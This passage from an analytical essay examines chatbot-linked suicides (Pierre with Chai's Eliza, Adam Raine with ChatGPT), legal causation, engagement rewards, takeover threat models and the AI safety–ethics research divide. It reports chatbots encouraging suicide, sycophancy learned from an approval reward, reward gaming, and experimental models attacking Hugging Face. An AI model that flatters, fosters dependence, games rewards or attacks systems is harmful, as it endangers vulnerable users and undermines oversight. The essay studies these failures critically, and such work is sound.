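which exceeds one half only when $R$ is greater than 2. Courts have used this reasoning in cases about drugs and chemicals. Researchers haven't measured $R$ for chatbots, so the families will have to rely mainly on evidence about the individual, above all the conversations themselves.

That evidence will differ from case to case. Tech Justice Law says that Mathias Habib had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. If so, OpenAI has no obvious alternative explanation like the one it offers for Raine's death. But Habib may have had an earlier problem that no one knew about. His family also says that he had used ChatGPT only occasionally for most of three years, which makes it harder to argue that long dependence on it gradually harmed him.

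Judges have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which can break the legal chain between an earlier wrong and the death. They have made exceptions, such as when the wrong caused a mental condition that took away the person's control. The families can reply that suicide was the very danger OpenAI's safeguards were supposed to reduce, so it can't count as unexpected.

Cases where a chatbot merely failed to raise an alarm are even harder. American law doesn't usually require anyone to rescue a stranger, though therapists can have special duties towards their patients. Courts have not settled whether a company takes on a similar duty once its software has flagged a user hundreds of times.

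The causal chain from chatbot to harm is longest when a user harms somebody else. Families of people killed in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University are suing OpenAI over the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* that the company asked a federal court in November to dismiss the amended suits, arguing that established law doesn't recognise such claims.

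## Whether one harm can be both misalignment and an ethical failure

A court can decide who must pay for a death without deciding what kind of failure led to it. In March 2023, readers of an online AI forum tried to work out what had gone wrong in the case of Pierre, the Belgian man. One asked whether the language model was too unreliable to do better, or capable but misaligned. Another blamed EleutherAI and Chai for releasing a model without the safety mechanisms that OpenAI used in ChatGPT.

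Unreliability and misalignment are the only two of these three diagnoses that can't both apply to a single reply, because an unreliable model could not have done better and a misaligned one could. Both faults could still appear in one conversation. When Eliza told Pierre that his wife and children were dead, the model, trained on fiction, may have made this up. When Eliza asked him why he had not acted sooner, Chai's system may have picked that reply because it was likely to keep him talking. The release can be at fault in either case, since a company can fail its users by giving them an unreliable chatbot or a misaligned one.

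If the Raines' allegations are true, OpenAI's standard techniques were not enough to keep ChatGPT from encouraging suicide, contrary to what the reader who blamed the release also believed. A company can use the known safety measures and still release a chatbot that encourages a despairing user toward suicide, so missing safeguards can't explain every case.

### Three things "both" could mean

Somebody who calls a death both a misalignment problem and an ethical failure could be making any of these claims, which run from weak to strong:

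- Two descriptions: people can describe the event accurately in the vocabulary of either field.
- Two causes: each field points to a different cause, and removing either one would have lowered the risk.
- Two incomplete accounts: neither field can fully explain the harm without the other.

Both descriptions plausibly fit Pierre's case. Eliza encouraged him to die, which a chatbot should not do to its user, and Chai had offered him the chatbot without a warning. But applying both descriptions doesn't identify what to fix, since they could refer to the same cause.

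The claim isn't empty, though, because some harms fit only one of the descriptions. A company might test its chatbot with psychiatrists for a year, and the chatbot might still learn a kind of flattery that appears only after hundreds of messages and that no known test detects. This would be misalignment without any obvious ethical failure. Another company might knowingly release a chatbot that often gets crisis hotline numbers wrong. That company would be behaving badly, but the wrong numbers would be a capability failure rather than misalignment.

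### Changing the training or changing the release

A thought experiment can test the claim about causes. The table lists what might have happened if each company had changed its chatbot's training but not the release, and then if it had changed only the release. These outcomes are guesses, because nobody can check what would have happened.

| | Better training, same release | Same training, more careful release |
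|---|---|---|
| Pierre and Eliza | Chai stops choosing replies for engagement and trains the model to urge despairing users to get help. The app still has no warnings. Eliza is less likely to encourage Pierre, though GPT-J may be too weak to help him much. | Chai tests its characters on suicidal messages, sees the results and holds the app back or blocks such conversations. Pierre never meets Eliza, or the conversation stops when he proposes to sacrifice himself. |
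| Adam Raine and ChatGPT | OpenAI trains GPT-4o not to give in during long conversations. The replies his parents quote become less likely, but he may still be suicidal without his family knowing. | GPT-4o stays the same, but reviewers read conversations that the software flags repeatedly and alert a teenager's parents. The harmful replies may still come, but an adult learns of the danger sooner. |

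The risk probably falls in all four cases, which supports the claim that there were two causes. The case of better training at Chai supports it least, because GPT-J might have answered badly whatever the company rewarded. The result for Pierre's release also depends on what Chai did, since a warning alone might have achieved little.

If OpenAI is right that ChatGPT did not cause Raine's death, training it to give better replies might not have saved him, but an alert to his parents still could have. The case for a more careful release therefore doesn't depend on whether the chatbot's replies made him worse.

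A company can't vary training and release as independently as the table does. A test before release protects people only if the company acts on the result, and the obvious response to a bad result is to retrain the model.

The harm also can't be divided between the two causes, because it needs both. Suppose a chatbot's training leaves a 20 per cent chance that it will give a particular user harmful encouragement at some point, and the precautions it is released with fail to stop this half the time. There is then a 10 per cent chance that the encouragement reaches him. Reducing either number to zero would eliminate this risk, so by that measure the training and the release each account for 100 per cent of it. It therefore makes little sense to ask what share of a death was a safety problem and what share was an ethics problem. A jury may still divide fault by percentage, but that is largely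 a judgment about how people behaved.

Whether each account is incomplete without the other depends on what it is used for. An engineer can stop rewarding long conversations without a theory of consent, and a legislator can require a suicide protocol without knowing how a reward model works. But someone trying to prevent further deaths needs both accounts. If Chai replaced its reward model but still judged its staff by retention, they would soon have a reason to bring the old one back. If the drafters of a law requiring crisis tests didn't know that replies can deteriorate in long conversations, a company could pass by testing only single messages.

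Safety engineers already have a method, System Theoretic Process Analysis, that covers both misalignment and ethical failure. At a Stanford meeting in November 2023, Shalaleh Rismani proposed using it to study AI (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*). Analysts first name the losses they want to avoid. They then map the controls on the system, look for control actions that could be unsafe, and work out how each could lead to a loss.

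At Chai, the loss would be a user's death. The controls would include the reward model, the decision to launch, any crisis warning and the law. Choosing the reply most likely to continue a conversation would be unsafe if the user was suicidal, and so would launching the app without a crisis test. The method requires analysts to know in advance which losses matter and to have some control over the system. Valenzuela and Harding warn that this can be difficult with chatbots, because users can write anything and get almost any reply.

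This sort of analysis is "sociotechnical", meaning it treats a technology together with the people and institutions around it. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* notes that such approaches have a long history in safety engineering. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use a similar standard to score papers from one to four on how well they integrate the two fields. A paper gets a three if it shows how one problem belongs to both fields, and a four only if it offers a joint definition, method or proposal.

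### Whose wishes the chatbot served

Calling a chatbot misaligned involves an ethical judgment, because the definition of misalignment refers to the people the chatbot should serve. Chai wanted a chatbot that kept people talking, and Eliza kept Pierre talking for six weeks. By that standard Eliza served Chai well, so calling it misaligned means judging that it should have served Pierre.

What a company rewards can differ from what it intends, and what it intends can differ from what its users need. AI safety researchers have mostly studied the gap between reward and intention, as with the cleaning robot that switches off its own vision. AI ethics has more to offer on the gap between a company's intentions and its users' needs.

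The GPT-4o update of April 2025 mainly shows a gap between reward and intention. OpenAI added a reward for users' approval, but the updated model flattered users in a way the company did not want, and it withdrew the update within days. Chai's case is more mixed. The company said it never intended to hurt anyone, and there is no reason to doubt this, so the encouragement of suicide was unintended. But Chai did intend to make its chatbots more emotional and engaging, and Pierre needed something that would send him back to his family and his doctor. A reward that perfectly matched Chai's intentions might still not have matched his needs.

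Outsiders can find it hard to tell which gap is responsible. A company's reaction after a scandal is weak evidence, because nearly any company would say it hadn't wanted the behaviour. What the company measured beforehand is better evidence, and in its published experiments Chai measured only engagement.

Valenzuela and Harding describe a mathematical argument that connects the two gaps. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell considered a designer who cares about several things but can give a system an objective that covers only some of them. They proved that, under mild assumptions, optimizing this partial objective hard enough makes the outcome arbitrarily bad by the designer's own standards. The system improves the things the objective covers by sacrificing the rest.

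Hadfield-Menell then pointed out that the same mathematics applies if the things left out matter to other people. As a toy example, let $e$ be engagement and $w$ the users' wellbeing, and suppose that every point of one costs a point of the other:

$$e + w = 10$$

Engagement and user wellbeing both start at 5 points, and the company rewards only engagement. When engagement reaches 10, wellbeing has fallen to 0, and when engagement reaches 20, wellbeing has fallen to −10. The company's figures improve throughout, but users end up worse off than they started, rather than just missing out on the benefits.

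Some people at the workshop doubted that the proof applies to real systems, because it assumes that the designer's goals are independent. Engagement and wellbeing are not fully independent, since a company loses a customer who dies or deletes the app. But this link is too weak to protect a small group. Suppose a change to a chatbot drives away all of the 0.15 per cent of users who show signs of suicidal planning, and everyone else uses it 30 per cent more. If all users had used it equally before, total use would still rise by 29.8 per cent.

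So choosing the objective is an ethical decision, even if the engineers don't think of it as one, because it determines whose losses count. Some researchers have tried to give more people a say in the choice. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic told the workshop about a project that asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The researchers trained a model on the rules that had enough support. That model performed as well as one trained on Anthropic's own rules and showed slightly less bias.

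One audience member worried that requiring consensus favours majority views. Suicidal users are a small minority, and most people might well vote for a chatbot that doesn't keep mentioning crisis lines. A team at Google DeepMind avoided part of this problem by holding discussions with groups marginalised in the United States, and the resulting rules also differed from the developers' own. In both projects, though, an AI company was involved and researchers made the final selection, so neither took the decision away from the industry.

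### Whether "misalignment" excuses the company

People in AI ethics have a reason to dislike the word "misaligned" even if it is accurate, because "the chatbot was misaligned" can sound as though something went wrong inside a machine and nobody was responsible. Bristow and colleagues describe a related difference. People in AI ethics tend to think that developers have a great deal of power over what their technology does and should answer for it, while people in AI safety are more likely to think that competition between companies and countries leaves developers with limited control.

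But explaining how a product failed doesn't excuse its maker. Tracing a plane crash to a badly designed part usually makes it easier to hold the manufacturer responsible. Research on reward models similarly directs attention to a decision that employees made. The families' claims of defective design depend on such explanations.

The complaint is fair when an explanation mentions only the model, as in "The model learned to flatter its users," which leaves out everyone at OpenAI. "OpenAI rewarded the model for users' approval, and it learned to flatter them" includes the company's role and is also a better technical explanation.

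The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House's science office, argued against a narrowly technical approach to AI safety. They argued that researchers should study the risks of an AI system in the context of the larger social system it belongs to, according to Lazar's summary in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*. Lazar said in his opening remarks at the Stanford workshop that this context includes incentives and power.

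*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) goes further and treats every technological system as political. On this view, making a system safe for everyone it affects requires both good engineering and continuing participation by citizens. It is reasonable to require that participation when deciding whether millions of lonely people should have artificial companions, though it would be a lot to ask before every software update.

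A company may know how to fix a chatbot but have little incentive to do it. Shapira and colleagues' penalty for endorsing false beliefs might make people use a chatbot less, and a company that adopted it alone could lose customers to a more agreeable rival. Krueger (2023), a safety researcher, makes this argument about existential risk in *Sociotechnical AI safety*. He says that safety is expensive and benefits everyone, so nobody has enough reason to pay for it, and that alignment techniques don't solve this problem.

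The incentive problem is less severe for chatbots than for extinction risk in one respect. No one would be left to sue if an AI system killed everyone, but families can sue OpenAI over harm done by a chatbot, and that threat gives the company some reason to pay for safety.

### Chatbots that simply don't work

Another objection is that calling a harm misalignment assumes too much about how well the AI product works. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argue that people in both fields often assume a system works and then worry about its values. In a database of more than 800 reported incidents, they found 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed. In Michigan, software called MIDAS falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. Brian Russell, one of the people accused, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state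 took two years to clear him.

Several of the failures they describe also fit the chatbot cases. Chai's app lacked safety features, ChatGPT's safeguards were not robust in long conversations, and nine American states now accuse OpenAI of overstating how safe its product is. None of these descriptions depends on what the model was pursuing, which is a good reason to test for a capability failure before calling a reply misaligned.

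Raji and colleagues also say that fears about badly chosen objectives presuppose that the industry can get AI to carry out any objective it clearly states. This doesn't fit Chai very well, because its engineers set out to make people talk for longer, a questionable goal, and they succeeded. One badly chosen objective can do harm even if the company can't achieve every objective it sets.

Like misalignment, the objection also raises the question of whose purposes count. Raji and colleagues admit that "working" is hard to define. It could mean that a product is fit for its intended use, that it lives up to the company's claims, or that it meets the expectations of everyone with a stake in it. Eliza may have been fit for the use Chai intended, but it didn't meet the expectations of Pierre's wife.

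They argue that a product that doesn't work shouldn't be on the market, so there is no need to weigh its harms against its benefits. That argument was powerful against MIDAS but is less so against ChatGPT, which works well enough for most people that a company or regulator still has to weigh its benefits against rare and terrible failures.

In 2022, Raji and colleagues also dismissed loss of control as an extremely premature concern. OpenAI's experimental models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, which makes that description harder to defend, though the attack did not amount to humanity losing control.

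### How closely chatbot harm resembles loss of control

Even if the deaths do involve misalignment, they might say little about the disasters that many people in AI safety fear. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, bases his argument on systems with three properties:

- Advanced capabilities: they can outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy.
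- Agentic planning: they make plans to achieve objectives and carry them out.
- Strategic awareness: they understand well enough what they could do if they gained power over people.

The basic concern in the 2022 version of Carlsmith's report is that advanced agents with the wrong objectives might have an incentive to disempower humans. Eliza had none of the three properties. It produced one reply at a time, and nothing suggests that Pierre's death was its objective or served one.

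Nate Soares, who campaigns against building superintelligence, worries about a danger even more remote from Eliza. He told The Tech (2026) that an AI could improve itself step by step, much as humans used stone hammers to make copper tools and eventually built factories. A safer companion app would hardly affect that danger. Soares wants companies to stop developing advanced AI.

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that superintelligence would be dangerous mainly because of the power it would give people and because it would make destructive technologies easier to create. He doubts that rogue machines are the fundamental problem. If he is right, a perfectly obedient system could be as dangerous as a misaligned one, and we can learn even less about the main risk from a chatbot that harms its user.

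A small harm can be continuous with a catastrophe in two ways. The same kind of mistake could produce both, or the small harm could help cause the catastrophe.

There is good evidence that the mistakes are similar. Carlsmith lists the use of proxies, measurable stand-ins for what people really want, as the first difficulty in controlling an AI's objectives. Chai used conversation length as a proxy. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) give another example of a shared cause in *What Is AI Safety?*, where they point out that language models can produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in their training text.

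The chatbot cases support one premise in the argument for existential risk, that companies will train systems on flawed proxies and release them before they understand the results. They don't support the premise that such systems will seek power. Someone already worried about loss of control has some reason to worry more, since two companies missed a fault that a few reporters or a psychiatrist could have found by typing messages. But companies might take more care when the possible damage is larger.

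It is harder to show that deaths like Pierre's could lead to a catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives the best-developed account of how smaller harms might do so. Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock it might once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which many minor emissions add up to a large total.

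Her illustration is set in 2040. AI assistants, some of which also serve as companions, constantly tailor their persuasion to each person. Misinformation has made rational public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments are too busy with crises at home to respond together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

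Pierre's death has no obvious place in this sequence, because the death of one man doesn't weaken a power grid or a financial market. Kasirzadeh notes that not all social risks have existential implications. But reliance could accumulate as very many people use chatbots that companies have designed to hold their attention. If a simple chatbot could reinforce one man's beliefs over six weeks, a better one might influence voters over several years. That is a reason to study chatbot dependence as a political risk, but nobody has shown that such dependence is weakening any society to the point of collapse.

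Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, and cites how COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can travel, but also that a connected world can recover, since scientists in several countries had vaccines within a year and no major state collapsed.

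She also answers the objection that accumulating risks are too complex to predict. She calls for people to monitor them and look for critical thresholds, which is sensible, but she leaves other research to set those thresholds. Until somebody sets them, we can't tell whether harm from chatbots is accumulating towards a catastrophe or is just a serious harm that continues.

Casper's *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* supports a more modest connection. Casper argues that great challenges tend to arrive as a series of developments that test how well people adapt, rather than as one pivotal moment. The chatbot deaths would be an early test of this kind. On that view, it matters a good deal that Chai's warning didn't stop the harmful answers, and that OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard tests only after Raine died.

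Fixing small harms could also make a large one worse. *AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024) compares AI development to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Equipment that lets him climb higher before he falls makes the fall worse. Similarly, safety measures could let AI systems become more powerful before they fail. If a chatbot stopped encouraging suicide, people would trust it more and might then let it make more important decisions.

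The argument works only if a serious failure is inevitable and safety measures can't keep the damage small. Even then, it implies that a company should leave a deadly fault in its chatbot as a warning to everyone else, which would be hard to defend.

### How much the word "safety" should cover

Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or use of AI systems, whatever the size of the harm. AI safety would then cover both a companion app trained with a bad reward and a runaway superintelligence. The field might seem to include everything, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini welcome most of this breadth.

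They compare this with two narrower definitions. One limits AI safety mainly to catastrophic harm from future systems, and the other to work that uses the methods of safety engineering. They argue that limiting the field to catastrophes draws arbitrary lines. For example, if two teams ran the same experiment on whether a chatbot yields to a despairing user, and only one added a paragraph about superintelligence, only that team would be doing AI safety. Limiting the field to engineering would leave out philosophical research on whether intelligent machines would seek power, which most people regard as central to AI safety.

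Their own definition does not include everything either. They say that many moral questions about AI are not mainly about reducing harm, such as who may legitimately hold power, whether people are owed an explanation for its own sake, and what justice requires for those whom a system has already hurt. Under their definition, AI safety includes a study of why ChatGPT's safeguards weaken in long conversations, but not the question of what OpenAI owes the Raines or whether a private company should write the rules for more than a million conversations a week about suicide.

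Harding and Kirk-Giannini's claim that a broad definition would also reduce more harm is less convincing. They imagine a research community that chooses projects purely by how much harm each is likely to prevent, and conclude that it would do better than one restricted to catastrophes or to engineering, which is almost true by definition. A real community has to guess how much harm a project will prevent, and it could guess badly. It might neglect the rarer danger of extinction because evidence for it is harder to collect than a count of deaths linked to chatbots. A specialised field can protect a subject from this neglect. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that research on catastrophes would still come first if it deserved to, but they suspect, without giving an estimate, that it often wouldn't.

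How broadly policymakers define "safety" affects which harms a policy covers. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* contrasts the White House's 2022 blueprint for an AI bill of rights, which counted discrimination as a safety matter, with SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 addressed catastrophic harm, such as mass casualties. A death like Adam Raine's would be a safety problem under the blueprint but would fall far short of the bill's threshold.

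Kasirzadeh warns in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Tech Policy Press) that a narrow meaning of "safety" can persuade the public that safeguards matter only in extreme situations, and that it sidelines engineers who are already repairing unreliable systems. Bristow and colleagues add that using "safety" only for extinction implies that biased policing software is not a safety matter for the people it affects. They also find "ethics" misleading, because wanting to protect future generations is itself a moral position.

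A broad definition of AI safety can also hide questions that would remain even if AI harmed no one. In November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris defined AI safety as covering the "full spectrum" of risk, from threats to humanity to threats to individuals and communities. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, observes that many people applauded her for including present harms, but that her speech still tied policy to "safe AI". A government that asks only whether a companion chatbot is safe may never ask whether people want companies to sell companionship to the lonely, or who should decide.

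## How far researchers in the two fields work together

Most researchers in AI ethics and AI safety publish separately. Two recent studies have tried to measure this separation. One maps who writes papers together, and the second examines what researchers in each field write about the other.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". On papers they had labelled by hand, the keywords had false positive rates of 41 per cent for safety and 56 per cent for ethics, so they had a language model check the matches. That left 6,442 papers.

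A paper counted as pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed otherwise. Each author got a label in the same way, based on all of their papers together.

| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
| All authors | 46.5% | 35.1% | 18.3% |
| Authors with two or more papers | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

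Roytburg and Miller drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper together. They report that 83.1 per cent of the links are between authors in the same field. Network researchers call this measure homophily, after people's tendency to associate with others like themselves.

The paper describes these as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". That can't be right, because 51 per cent of the authors in the network are mixed. A purely safety author also can't share a link with a purely ethics author, because the keywords of their joint paper would count towards both authors' labels and make at least one of them mixed. A calculation covering only pure authors would therefore have given 100 per cent.

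The figures for each field suggest what happened instead. Safety authors have 73.5 per cent of their links within safety, and ethics authors have 68.2 per cent within ethics. For every link between the fields, there are therefore 0.735/0.265 = 2.77 links within safety and 0.682/0.318 = 2.14 within ethics. The share that stays within a field is

$$\frac{2.77+2.14}{2.77+2.14+1}=0.831$$

This matches the published figure and leaves no room for a third group. Roytburg and Miller probably assigned each mixed author to the field that author's papers leaned towards, though they don't say so. If 60 per cent of the keywords for each of two authors were about safety, a link between them would then count as within safety, even though both also work on ethics.

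Labelling authors this way inflates the result, because co-authors share at least one paper, and its keywords make them more likely to get the same label. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks in which they had shuffled the labels at random, but shuffling removes this similarity, so the comparison can't correct for it. A fairer test would label each pair using only the papers they didn't write together. If people chose co-authors without regard to field, about 51 per cent of links would be within one field. The gap between 51 and 83 per cent suggests that some of the separation is likely real, but the true figure is probably lower than 83 per cent.

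Roytburg and Miller also claim in their abstract that 5 per cent of papers carry more than 85 per cent of the connections between the fields, but the table behind this claim is about authors, not papers. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, and found that 88.1 per cent of these chains ran through the best-connected 5 per cent of authors. With the field labels shuffled, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. A few prolific people connect almost everybody at these conferences, whatever their field, so this is weak evidence of a divide.

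The lengths of the co-authorship chains don't show two closed camps either. Counting a direct co-author as one step away, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with 23.6 per cent of pairs of safety authors and 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics authors. Ethics researchers seem to work in scattered groups that are, on average, slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

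### What papers say about the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took about half of their 3,555 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and the rest from a collection of safety research that includes preprints. They had GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI language model, read each paper and score it from 1 to 4 on two scales. The engagement scale measures how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions, and the integration scale measures how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, so each paper falls into one of four modes depending on whether it is high or low on each scale.

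| Mode | Engagement | Integration | What the paper does | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | Keeps to its own field | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | Uses both fields' concerns but avoids their disagreements | 72 | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | Sets out the disagreements and looks for common ground | 59 | 1.19% | 2.14% |
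| Radical confrontation | High | Low | Rejects the other field's position | 32 | 1.48% | 0.34% |

(The table leaves out 19 papers whose full text the researchers couldn't get.)

To check the model, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves: the 172 that it had initially put in one of the three rarer modes and 100 others chosen at random. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Agreement was mediocre, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where they disagreed with the model, they read its reasons and changed their own scores if persuaded. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but the revised scores are a less independent check, because reading a plausible argument makes people more likely to accept its conclusion.

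The random sample is also small. Even if the model had been right about all 100 papers in the sample, it could still have misjudged up to about 3 per cent of the disengaged papers. That would be around 100 papers, which is a large number compared with the 163 in the rarer modes.

Papers counted in the 95.4 per cent total for disengagement may still cover the other field's subjects. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh told the model not to count a shared topic as engagement, so a safety paper that also tests for bias gets the lowest engagement score unless it discusses AI ethics as a field. Some papers also have no obvious reason to discuss the other field's concerns, as when a paper on fairer loan decisions leaves out loss of control. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh didn't compare any other pair of neighbouring fields, so 95.4 per cent may be normal for such pairs.

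The difference in confrontation is clearer. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field, which fits Häggström's impression that most calls for the other side to step back come from AI ethics. The counts are small, though, at 26 papers and 6. The study also leaves out social media and forums such as LessWrong, where safety researchers may be less polite. Some confrontation is useful. One example is Raji and colleagues' argument that people who fear losing control of AI assume it works better than it often does, which can be checked against evidence.

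Bridging papers mostly deal with values. About 31 per cent of them discuss moral reasoning, compared with 10 per cent of disengaged papers. None of the 59 bridging papers deals with robustness (whether a system keeps working under attack or in unfamiliar conditions), although 20 per cent of disengaged papers do. A chatbot whose safeguards weaken after hundreds of messages has roughly this kind of problem, so there has been little bridging work of the kind needed for the chatbot cases.

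### Two names that can meet in one conversation

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also listed the risks that each field studies. They put emotional over-reliance on the ethics list, under harms from human-computer interaction, and sycophancy on the safety list, among risks from systems that pursue goals their designers didn't intend.

A single user can experience both the problems that safety researchers study and those that ethics researchers study. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that nobody else understands him, and it agrees. He comes back the next night because it agreed, and after a few months he confides in no one else. A safety researcher reading the logs would notice the agreement, and an ethics researcher would notice the dependence. When the chatbot Eliza told Pierre that he loved it more than his wife, its reply could have been an example of either problem.

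Neither field had studied these risks much by July 2025, when the collection of papers ends. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted 17 papers on emotional dependency, five on psychosis or suicidal thoughts triggered by AI, and five on sycophancy, against 843 on bias in automated decisions. The Raines had not yet sued OpenAI, so the numbers have probably grown. In a later analysis of the 163 papers in the rarer modes, another language model grouped sycophancy, emotional distress and manipulation into one theme. Only three of those papers dealt with sycophancy.

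Separate names matter if they lead researchers to measure only half of the problem. The trial by MIT and OpenAI measured users' dependence but didn't vary how readily the chatbot agreed with them. Shapira and colleagues measured agreement with false beliefs but didn't follow any users. So neither study can show whether a less sycophantic chatbot makes people less dependent. It might, because people would enjoy it less, but it could also make them more dependent, because they would have better reason to trust it. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to a more or a less sycophantic version and follow both groups for several months.

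Two papers from 2026, *DelusionEval* and *Who's in Charge?*, come closer by connecting a model's behaviour to a person's interests, though neither follows what happened to people afterwards.

### Joint conferences and reports

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) has both fields in its name. Its first conference brought experts on AI safety and ethics together at the OECD in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025, according to ICT4Peace, which took part. Its second conference took place in Paris from 24 to 26 February 2026. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* put attendance at more than 800 researchers from 65 countries. The German research centre DFKI helped organise a workshop at the second conference on working across disciplines.

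The 2026 conference had a broad programme. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes a panel on AI and human values that included an index of AI and human rights. Jožef Stefan Institute's *Global Experts Gather in Paris for International Conference* reports that the conference stressed the need for international "red lines" for AI development.

Roytburg and Miller point out that IASEAI's own call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks, so people can attend the same conference and still go to different sessions. They want joint tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both groups. This would increase the number of links between the fields, but some compulsory co-authors might contribute little to the work.

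They also propose shared benchmarks, such as one that requires a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat groups fairly. A chatbot version could test whether a model still responds well to a suicidal user after 300 messages, and whether it responds equally well to teenagers, older people and those writing in a second language.

Governments also read joint reports. Roytburg and Miller complain that the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, whose lead author is Bengio, concentrated on technical control and existential risk and largely neglected bias and fairness. However, an October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) has a passage on companion chatbots that lists emotional dependence, the reinforcement of harmful beliefs and reported cases of self-harm together. It calls the possible risks underexplored and notes that companions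 may also reduce loneliness and depression. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the MIT and OpenAI trial, research on harm from dependence on Replika, and research finding that companions reduce loneliness.

A report that covers both subjects is useful to a minister who will read only one report. But it summarises existing research, so it can't make up for experiments that nobody has run.

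### The case for staying separate

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour bridging the two fields through work on shared problems, but not in every case. Separate fields can pursue ideas that a compromise would dilute. Researchers who stay out of the dispute can concentrate on a concrete task and may keep their funding out of political fights. Even confrontation can be productive, because it makes people say what they accept as evidence and whose judgment they trust.

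Results can also be more convincing when the two fields work independently. If an engineer studying reward models and a sociologist studying lonely users both conclude that a product is harmful, their agreement is stronger evidence than if they had planned the research together. A merged field would need common priorities, and the side with more money might set them.

When the two fields work separately, problems that concern both get too little attention, and each field reinvents the other's ideas. Fixing a problem in one field can also cause one in the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research showing that methods for reducing toxic language can make a model biased against marginalised groups. Similarly, a filter trained to detect suicidal messages might miss messages written in teenage slang, and an engineer who looked only at its average accuracy wouldn't notice.

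How much collaboration between the two fields matters depends on the subject. Researchers measuring bias in loan decisions can ignore work on power-seeking and miss little, but those studying why lonely people return to a chatbot would miss much more if they ignored how its operator trained it to reply.

### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reasons

Researchers can cooperate on policy without merging their fields. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow from constitutional law the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do but disagree about why. It suits cases where people share an urgent practical problem and are unlikely to resolve their underlying disagreement soon. Their examples include the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which countries could support without settling their philosophical differences.

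Stix and Maas think a united group has more influence, and warn that politicians may treat divided experts as competing interest groups. They cite nanotechnology, where a public quarrel in 2003 between the scientists Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley left people with a lasting caricature of the field. They contrast this with the scientists who opposed missile defences during the Cold War, whose agreement on concrete goals contributed to the 1972 treaty limiting such defences. A few chosen cases can't show that unity caused the better outcome, but the mechanism is plausible.

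They suggest four areas for agreement: norms for publishing risky research, military AI, the integrity of public debate, and protection from systems that covertly shape what people think and do. The last is the most relevant to chatbots. Some people would support such protection because companies already manipulate their customers, and others because a future government or generation might use AI to make its values permanent.

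The same approach could work for testing chatbots. Researchers in the two fields could support a law requiring companies to test a chatbot in long conversations with simulated suicidal users before release, and to publish the results, without agreeing about extinction. Ethics researchers could support it because the public has a right to know the risks, and safety researchers because long tests reveal learned behaviour that short ones miss.

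California may already have an agreement of this kind in Adam's Law, which covers both flattery, the safety field's concern, and emotional reliance, the ethics field's concern, without identifying either as the real problem. But legislators wrote the law, so its wording doesn't prove that researchers from the two fields worked together.

Stix and Maas admit that such an agreement may rest on a principle too vague to require anything, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development". They recommend tying each agreement to a concrete policy, such as certification with named tests. They also see these agreements as temporary, because agreeing early can cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy.

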